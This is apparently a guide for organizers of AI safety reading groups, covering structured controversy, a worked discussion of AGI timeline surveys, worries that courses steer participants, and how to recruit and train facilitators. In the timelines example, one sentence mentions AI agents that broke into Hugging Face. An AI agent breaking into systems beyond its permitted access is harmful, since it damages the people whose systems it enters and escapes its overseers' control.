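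Johnson and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in a meta-analysis. Students who used it outperformed those who held a conventional debate by an average of 0.40 standard deviations on measures of achievement and decision quality, based on six studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the controversy groups did better than about 66% of the debaters. The advantage over groups that avoided disagreement and compromised quickly was 0.68 standard deviations, based on 15 studies. Students also liked each other more after a controversy than after a debate.

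These results are encouraging, but the researchers developed the method themselves, and some comparisons rest on little evidence. The largest advantage over debate, 1.35 standard deviations for reasoning, comes from a single study. *Energizing Learning* (2009), a later review, also reports positive outcomes, but these too come from its authors' own meta-analysis. Neither source shows how the method compares with ordinary conversation in a good reading group.

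Johnson and colleagues also warn that in competitive settings people tend to reject both the opposing ideas and the person who holds them. A group that tries the method shouldn't keep score or vote on who won.

### An example: "AI that matters is decades away"

Suppose a participant says, "AI that matters is decades away, so there's no point worrying about it now." The facilitator first asks what kind of AI would matter. After a few attempts, the participant accepts this restatement: "AI won't be able to do most office jobs for at least 20 years, and until then companies and regulators can handle its risks in the usual way." The objection has two premises, one about when AI will be able to do most office jobs and one about how its risks can be handled until then.

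Somebody will probably cite a survey to dispute the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) seems to support the skeptic. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AGI would arrive, and the median expert said 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

The milestone was very broad, though. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance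 of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The skeptic can fairly cite the panel to support "probably decades", but the group should also consider the roughly one-in-five chance within 13 years, which is hard to ignore.

Someone else might cite *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports surveys for Anthropic that seem to point the other way. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These percentages are shares of people, so they don't mean that staff thought there was a 91% chance of AI having that ability by then.

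The two surveys also ask about different things. An AI could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a payroll department, so one person could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone in 2050. The respondents differ as well. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they have a financial interest in it, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work there.

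The facilitator can then ask what would change each side's mind about the date. The institute's panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts take to do it. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The skeptic might agree to move to an earlier date if AI could reliably complete month-long projects by 2028, while the other side might move to a later one if progress on this measure stopped for two years.

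Facilitators should check when any forecasts they bring were made, because opinions change quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, almost nobody in its sample moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did.

Neither survey covers the second premise, that ordinary methods can handle the risks until then. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view close to the skeptic's. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will take decades to spread because people and institutions adapt slowly. The institute's panel forecast when a system would be on sale, not when companies would reorganize around it, so even a much earlier date would not refute this argument. Someone who disagrees could reply that AI can cause trouble without replacing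 office workers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

The group may find at this point that it cares less about the date than it thought. To finish, the skeptic could argue for preparing now, and someone worried about AI could argue for waiting.

### Do introductory courses steer people?

Some skeptics object to the course itself because they suspect that the readings, questions and facilitators all lead to the same conclusion. Some people in the field share this concern. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that organizers may promote arguments for AI safety while neglecting the counterarguments. Participants may then defer to the readings or the facilitator, or skim a text and accept its conclusion without understanding the argument.

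Published materials show how this can happen. *Running Program Sessions* includes a set of questions on whether people should ration their help as a doctor does in an emergency, with every answer already filled in as "yes". That guide is for effective altruism courses, but an AI safety version would be easy to write. An organizer commenting on *AI safety university organizing* recalls presenting a course as an exploration of AI's effects on society, so that the more serious risks came as a "gradual realization". The phrase presupposes what participants would conclude. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* advises groups that want to focus on catastrophic risks to establish that focus in their culture before they expand. This is reasonable for a club with a stated purpose, but it may make newcomers less willing to voice disagreement.

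In the survey at the end of AGISF's 2021 round, about 42% of respondents said they were now more concerned about AI risks, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Only 83 of the 168 participants responded, so these percentages represent roughly 35 people who became more concerned and four who became less concerned.

One would expect an imbalance that large if the course steers people, but also if the arguments are good and people hadn't heard them before. Those who became more concerned said, among other things, that they better understood how AI could cause harm and how few people were working on it. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and skeptics may have been more likely to drop out or ignore the form.

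Defenders of these courses can point out that about half of the respondents didn't change their level of concern. The University of British Columbia group also found little sign that its sessions had changed participants' career plans. It asked them anonymously whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the answers of 22 people after the first session differed only slightly from those of 16 people after the last. One of the founders was surprised that the arguments hadn't had more effect. But people can adopt a belief without changing their career, so this result is only a partial reply.

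A better test is whether participants can explain the arguments against their own view. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* recommends checking whether people can argue for or against a claim, and advises against running conversations to persuade anyone. It also recommends that participants challenge weak ideas, including those of skeptics. As a counterargument, it notes that people may be able to do useful work without examining every argument themselves. That may be true of someone who has already chosen a job in the field, but an introductory course should help people decide whether to choose one.

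Skeptical readings help if the group takes them seriously. *AI as Normal Technology* would work well in the second or third week, before participants have settled on a view. If it comes at the end, after six weeks of arguments for concern, people will tend to read it looking for errors. If someone in the group finds it persuasive, that person should summarize it.

Groups can also try to reduce deference. The Berkeley groups that Ninell helped run in 2022 had a rule against mentioning one's background. It was meant to stop people from deferring to more experienced members, and to make everyone explain their claims instead of relying on where they had worked. Ninell reports that people questioned more and seemed to defer less, though some still signaled expertise through their familiarity with technical concepts.

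The rule has a drawback, since experience is sometimes relevant evidence. Someone who has trained large models may know that a text describes the process wrongly, and a participant who works for an AI company has an interest that others might want to know about. A milder version would let people describe what they have seen or done if they also explain why it supports their claim.

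## Choosing and training facilitators

Facilitators need to know the facts to correct errors and understand the argument to find the premise people disagree about. A group that recruits facilitators has to decide how much they must know, then train them to lead a discussion.

### How much a facilitator needs to know

In fall 2022, all but one of the facilitators in the Harvard and MIT groups had done research on the topic of their reading group, and most were PhD students. The organizers write in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that this improved the discussions and made the program more credible. They think they found so many qualified facilitators partly because they confirmed most of them over the summer. But facilitators' research experience doesn't guarantee that participants keep coming, since MIT lost significantly more of them than Harvard did with similar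 facilitators.

The bar also kept most ordinary members from facilitating the introductory course. Many were also too busy for the groups' research program, so they had little to take part in besides a weekly meeting and the retreats. The organizers later thought they had neglected these members. Keeping members from facilitating does more harm in a small group, because leading a section is one of the few things it can offer someone who has finished the course.

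In the Berkeley groups of summer 2022, the facilitators were mostly working through the material for the first time. Ninell, one of the facilitators, found that people talked freely because nobody cut off a discussion for straying from the topic. However, more questions went unanswered, and the groups felt less sure of themselves. Ninell would prefer facilitators who have already taken the course, but thinks a group that can't find any should still go ahead.

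Unanswered questions matter more in some weeks than in others. If nobody can say whether a case shows inner or outer misalignment, people may go home with the wrong answer. An expert in the room might have prevented that, but couldn't have settled when AGI will arrive.

AGISF's 2021 facilitators mostly fell between these extremes. By the organizers' rough count, 11 of the 28 had a computer science undergraduate's background, and only four had a PhD or professional experience in machine learning. All 28 had read about AI safety before. For the next round, the organizers looked for people who knew at least half of the readings or concepts and could summarize them. A volunteer group could test for this by asking each candidate to explain two of the readings without notes.

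The larger programs set different standards for facilitators. AI Safety Fundamentals required them to know the curriculum and to have worked in a relevant area. BlueDot Impact's more recent job posting, *Facilitator*, requires knowledge "well beyond our curriculum" and direct experience in the field. AI Safety, Ethics and Society, a course from the Center for AI Safety, requires significant prior engagement with AI safety, but this can come from a student group.

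For EA Virtual Programs, the Centre for Effective Altruism's online courses, *Facilitating Virtual Programs* lists organizational skills as a requirement for facilitators and subject knowledge as a bonus, because participants are more likely to show up and do the reading if their facilitator is punctual and organized. This seems the right priority for a student group too. A reliable facilitator who knows the texts will probably help a cohort more than a researcher who cancels twice.

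### Options between expert and beginner

A program can put two facilitators in each section, as MIT AI Alignment does during the fall and spring. One can know the material while the other keeps track of who hasn't spoken. This doesn't have to take more volunteers if sections are larger. Twenty participants need four facilitators whether they meet in two sections of ten with two facilitators each or four sections of five with one each.

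Groups can also recruit from past cohorts. Someone who took the course last semester has read the texts and remembers what was confusing. Some of AGISF's 2021 facilitators had each participant choose a week, summarize its readings and chair the discussion. An organizer can do the same to find good candidates. Anyone who does this well and enjoys it could then assist an experienced facilitator for a few weeks before leading a cohort alone.

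Georgia Tech's group uses a similar approach for its organizers. According to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026*, new organizers start with a two-week work trial, which shows how quickly they respond and whether they put in the hours. The group also pairs new team members with experienced ones, and each pair meets for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Pairing would also suit new facilitators, who often leave a session with a question too small to raise with the whole team.

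If nobody in the group has much technical knowledge, a researcher or PhD student may agree to answer questions by email. The Berkeley groups wrote their open questions in shared notes to ask an expert later. This only works if someone collects the questions and sends them.

Organizers should tell volunteers how much time they are agreeing to. EA Virtual Programs estimates 2.5 to 4 hours a week for each cohort, and AI Safety Fundamentals estimated about five. Over eight weeks, that is 20 to 40 hours. Organizers may also want to name a backup facilitator before the course starts, which AGISF's organizers considered after their 2021 round.

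### How training developed

AGISF offered its 2021 facilitators a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and took turns role-playing a facilitator in a difficult discussion. They also received a guide with tips and prompts for each week. Some cohorts thrived, but a few lost almost all their participants, and the organizers concluded that they needed to vet and train facilitators better. They were guessing at the cause, and also blamed poor matching and difficulties with rescheduling.

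In early 2023, BlueDot Impact asked Saeri and Noetel, two academics with long teaching experience, to help redesign its facilitator training. The facilitators already knew the subject but needed teaching skills. The new version had two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with one to two hours of reading or written exercises as preparation.

AI Safety Fundamentals later lengthened the sessions but still spread the training over two weeks. Each week, new facilitators studied on their own for two hours and joined a two-hour discussion led by BlueDot staff. BlueDot paid them for all eight hours, which covered facilitation rather than AI safety. Other programs still train facilitators much faster. AI Safety, Ethics and Society, for example, gave its facilitators one hour of training in fall 2025. No program appears to have published a comparison showing whether the extra seven hours help.

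Outside groups can use BlueDot Impact's material but have to run the training themselves. *Running versions of our courses 2026* offers the resources, exercises and session plans from BlueDot's training course online, and invites groups with promising participants to apply for small grants, which can cover a stipend. Organizers who would rather have someone else run the training can look to other programs. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open* offered facilitator training to local groups that joined its program that year. Pathfinder, a fellowship for student organizers run by the nonprofit Kairos, holds workshops on facilitating in-person courses and pairs organizers with mentors.

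### From volunteers to Teaching Fellows

For years, a shortage of facilitators limited how many people BlueDot could teach. In 2022 the team messaged contacts at the last minute to ask for help. Jones (2024) notes in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators still limited places on that course.

BlueDot addressed this by giving more cohorts to fewer people. Facilitators had usually taken one or two cohorts. In June 2024 BlueDot introduced Teaching Fellows, who take five to ten cohorts on part-time to full-time contracts and help improve the curriculum. A course with 40 cohorts needs 20 to 40 ordinary facilitators, or four to eight Teaching Fellows. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* listed pay of £4,900 to £9,600 for a 16-week round, at roughly 15 to 30 hours a week.

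An ordinary facilitator at AI Safety Fundamentals earned £1,180 for one cohort and £940 for each additional one. The program estimated that this came to £27 to £40 an hour, based on data from earlier facilitators. But it also estimated that the role took about five hours a week for 14 weeks, which works out to about £17 an hour for a facilitator with one cohort. In a more recent posting, BlueDot offers $250 a session, or about $50 an hour, and $150 for each additional group because the preparation is already done.

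BlueDot claims that people who facilitate several cohorts provide a better learning experience, do more to help participants have an impact after the course, and give more nuanced feedback on the curriculum. This is plausible, since someone who leads the same session five times in a week can correct problems from one session in the next.

However, BlueDot doesn't appear to have published data comparing the two groups. It first made these claims when it launched the role, so they presumably came from watching facilitators who had already chosen to take several cohorts. Those people may have been unusually keen or skilled, and might have led one cohort just as well. Later Teaching Fellows also had to pass a test, which for BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance* meant leading a practice session while the interviewers played participants.

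The results of the June 2024 alignment course also don't show whether Teaching Fellows did better than other facilitators, because BlueDot Impact gives the figures for the course as a whole. The share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%, which BlueDot suspects was due to changes to the project phase. Attendance at session 8 fell slightly, which it suspects was due to an extra week. BlueDot records attendance and scores projects, so it could compare the two groups of facilitators, ideally after assigning cohorts to them at random.

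A student group can't offer anyone 30 hours of paid work a week, but it could ask its best facilitator to lead two cohorts. Based on AI Safety Fundamentals' estimates, a second cohort adds about three hours a week, because the facilitator has already reviewed the texts. But if that person falls ill or has exams, both cohorts lose their facilitator.

### A role-play exercise

New facilitators need to practice interrupting people politely, because reading about it isn't enough to do it well. EA Virtual Programs trained about 100 facilitators in online sessions and spent half of the main session on role-play. In small groups, one person moderated a discussion while the others played difficult participants. The group then talked about how it had gone, swapped roles and did it again.

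A group of four could use these cards:

| Role | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Moderator | Ask the question, and get two people to respond to each other |
| Talker | Answer everything first, and at length |
| Quiet participant | You have a good idea, but share it only if someone asks you directly |
| Wanderer | Keep bringing the conversation back to a film about robots |

The question should be easy to improvise on, such as "Should we let people use AI to summarize the readings?" Some participants in the EA Virtual Programs training found the topics too hard to act out and wanted more sample lines. The organizer planned to tell people they could depart from the script or stop a scene early.

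Each round has four minutes of discussion and four of feedback. The original version had five and three, but four people said the feedback was too short, and the complaint didn't come up again after the change. During feedback, the moderator could first explain what they were trying to do. The others then describe how it felt, which the moderator can't see. The quiet participant might say, "When you asked whether anyone else had thoughts, I assumed you meant someone else." The moderator can use the last minute to replay that moment with a direct question.

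With four people, everyone can moderate once in about 40 minutes. In later rounds, the person playing the wanderer could instead play a skeptic who is right about one thing and wrong about another, so the moderator has to correct the error without dismissing the valid point.

Of the 82 people who named the most valuable part of the training, 80 chose the role-play and the feedback after it, and two chose a presentation on common pitfalls. Ten of the 70 who suggested improvements wanted more time for role-play. The preference for role-play was strong, but the main alternative was a presentation that some found obvious or repetitive, and nobody checked whether the role-play changed how people led their cohorts.

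### What one evaluation measured

After their work for BlueDot, Saeri and Noetel ran similar training for effective altruism organizers in Australia and New Zealand. They invited 11 people to two two-hour workshops, with one to two hours of preparation for each. In one activity, a participant led a discussion for about 15 minutes, and everyone then wrote feedback. In another, the group criticized an existing learning activity and redesigned it, with a different person leading each half.

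*What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* reports mostly positive results. Nine people answered a survey before the course and seven answered one afterward. Average confidence rose by 0.5 on a five-point scale, with the largest gain in managing participants and the smallest in asking questions. The median participant rated the training "very helpful", the top of the scale, and five of the seven gave it a 9 or 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

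Three months later, participants reported that they listened more actively, summarized more and checked whether people had understood. They also reported more participation at their events, but little effect on the wider community.

With so few people, the rise in average confidence could come partly from who answered the second survey. Suppose seven people rated their confidence at 4 before the course and two rated it at 2, for an average of about 3.6. If only the two less confident people skipped the second survey, the average would rise to 4 even if nobody's confidence had changed. There was also no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from ordinary practice.

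Confidence scores also don't measure skill. One participant wrote that the course had shown them how much they still had to learn about a topic they had thought was easy. That is a good result, but it could lower a confidence score. Above all, the evaluation didn't test the members of these facilitators' groups, so it can't show that group members learned more. The facilitators reported the increase in participation themselves, after a course that had taught them to look for it.

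Saeri and Noetel also doubt that the training would be easy to scale. Some participants most valued how the leaders made it safe to fail, hear criticism and try again. Copying the session plan can't reproduce this, so whoever runs the training has to be willing to make mistakes in front of the others.

### A training plan for one evening

This two-hour plan is for four to eight new facilitators and one experienced person. Beforehand, everyone reads the first week's course texts and drafts answers to that week's questions.

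| Time | Activity | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | Food and introductions | Each person names one thing they are nervous about |
| 0:10–0:25 | Facilitator guide | Read one or two pages in silence (5 min), then discuss them (10) |
| 0:25–1:05 | Role-play in fours | Four rounds of cards (1), discussion (4), feedback (4) and swapping (1) |
| 1:05–1:15 | Break | |
| 1:15–1:45 | Rehearsal of the first session | In pairs, each person explains the norms and asks the opening question (10 each), then everyone fixes the session plan (10) |
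| 1:45–1:55 | Hard questions | Practice answering questions about the texts, including with "I don't know" |
| 1:55–2:00 | Next steps | Assign cohorts, partners and backups |

Trainees read the guide during the meeting because they may not read it at home. In the EA Virtual Programs training, four trainees asked for a written summary much like the one they had already received. The experienced person should moderate first in the role-play and ask for criticism, to show the others that mistakes are acceptable. With five to seven trainees, the experienced person can fill an empty place in a group, or a group of three can drop the wanderer role.

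During the hard questions, trainees should practice writing the question down and promising to find an answer by the next meeting. If a group has only an hour for training, it should keep the role-play (40 minutes) and the paired part of the rehearsal (20 minutes), and send out the guide in advance.

After the second week of the course, each new facilitator can sit in on their partner's session and count how many people speak and how often their partner does. This takes no extra training and gives the pair something specific to discuss. Participants can also point out problems while there is still time to fix them. One facilitator at BlueDot Impact makes this easier by pasting a link to an anonymous feedback form into the group's shared document at the end of sessions.
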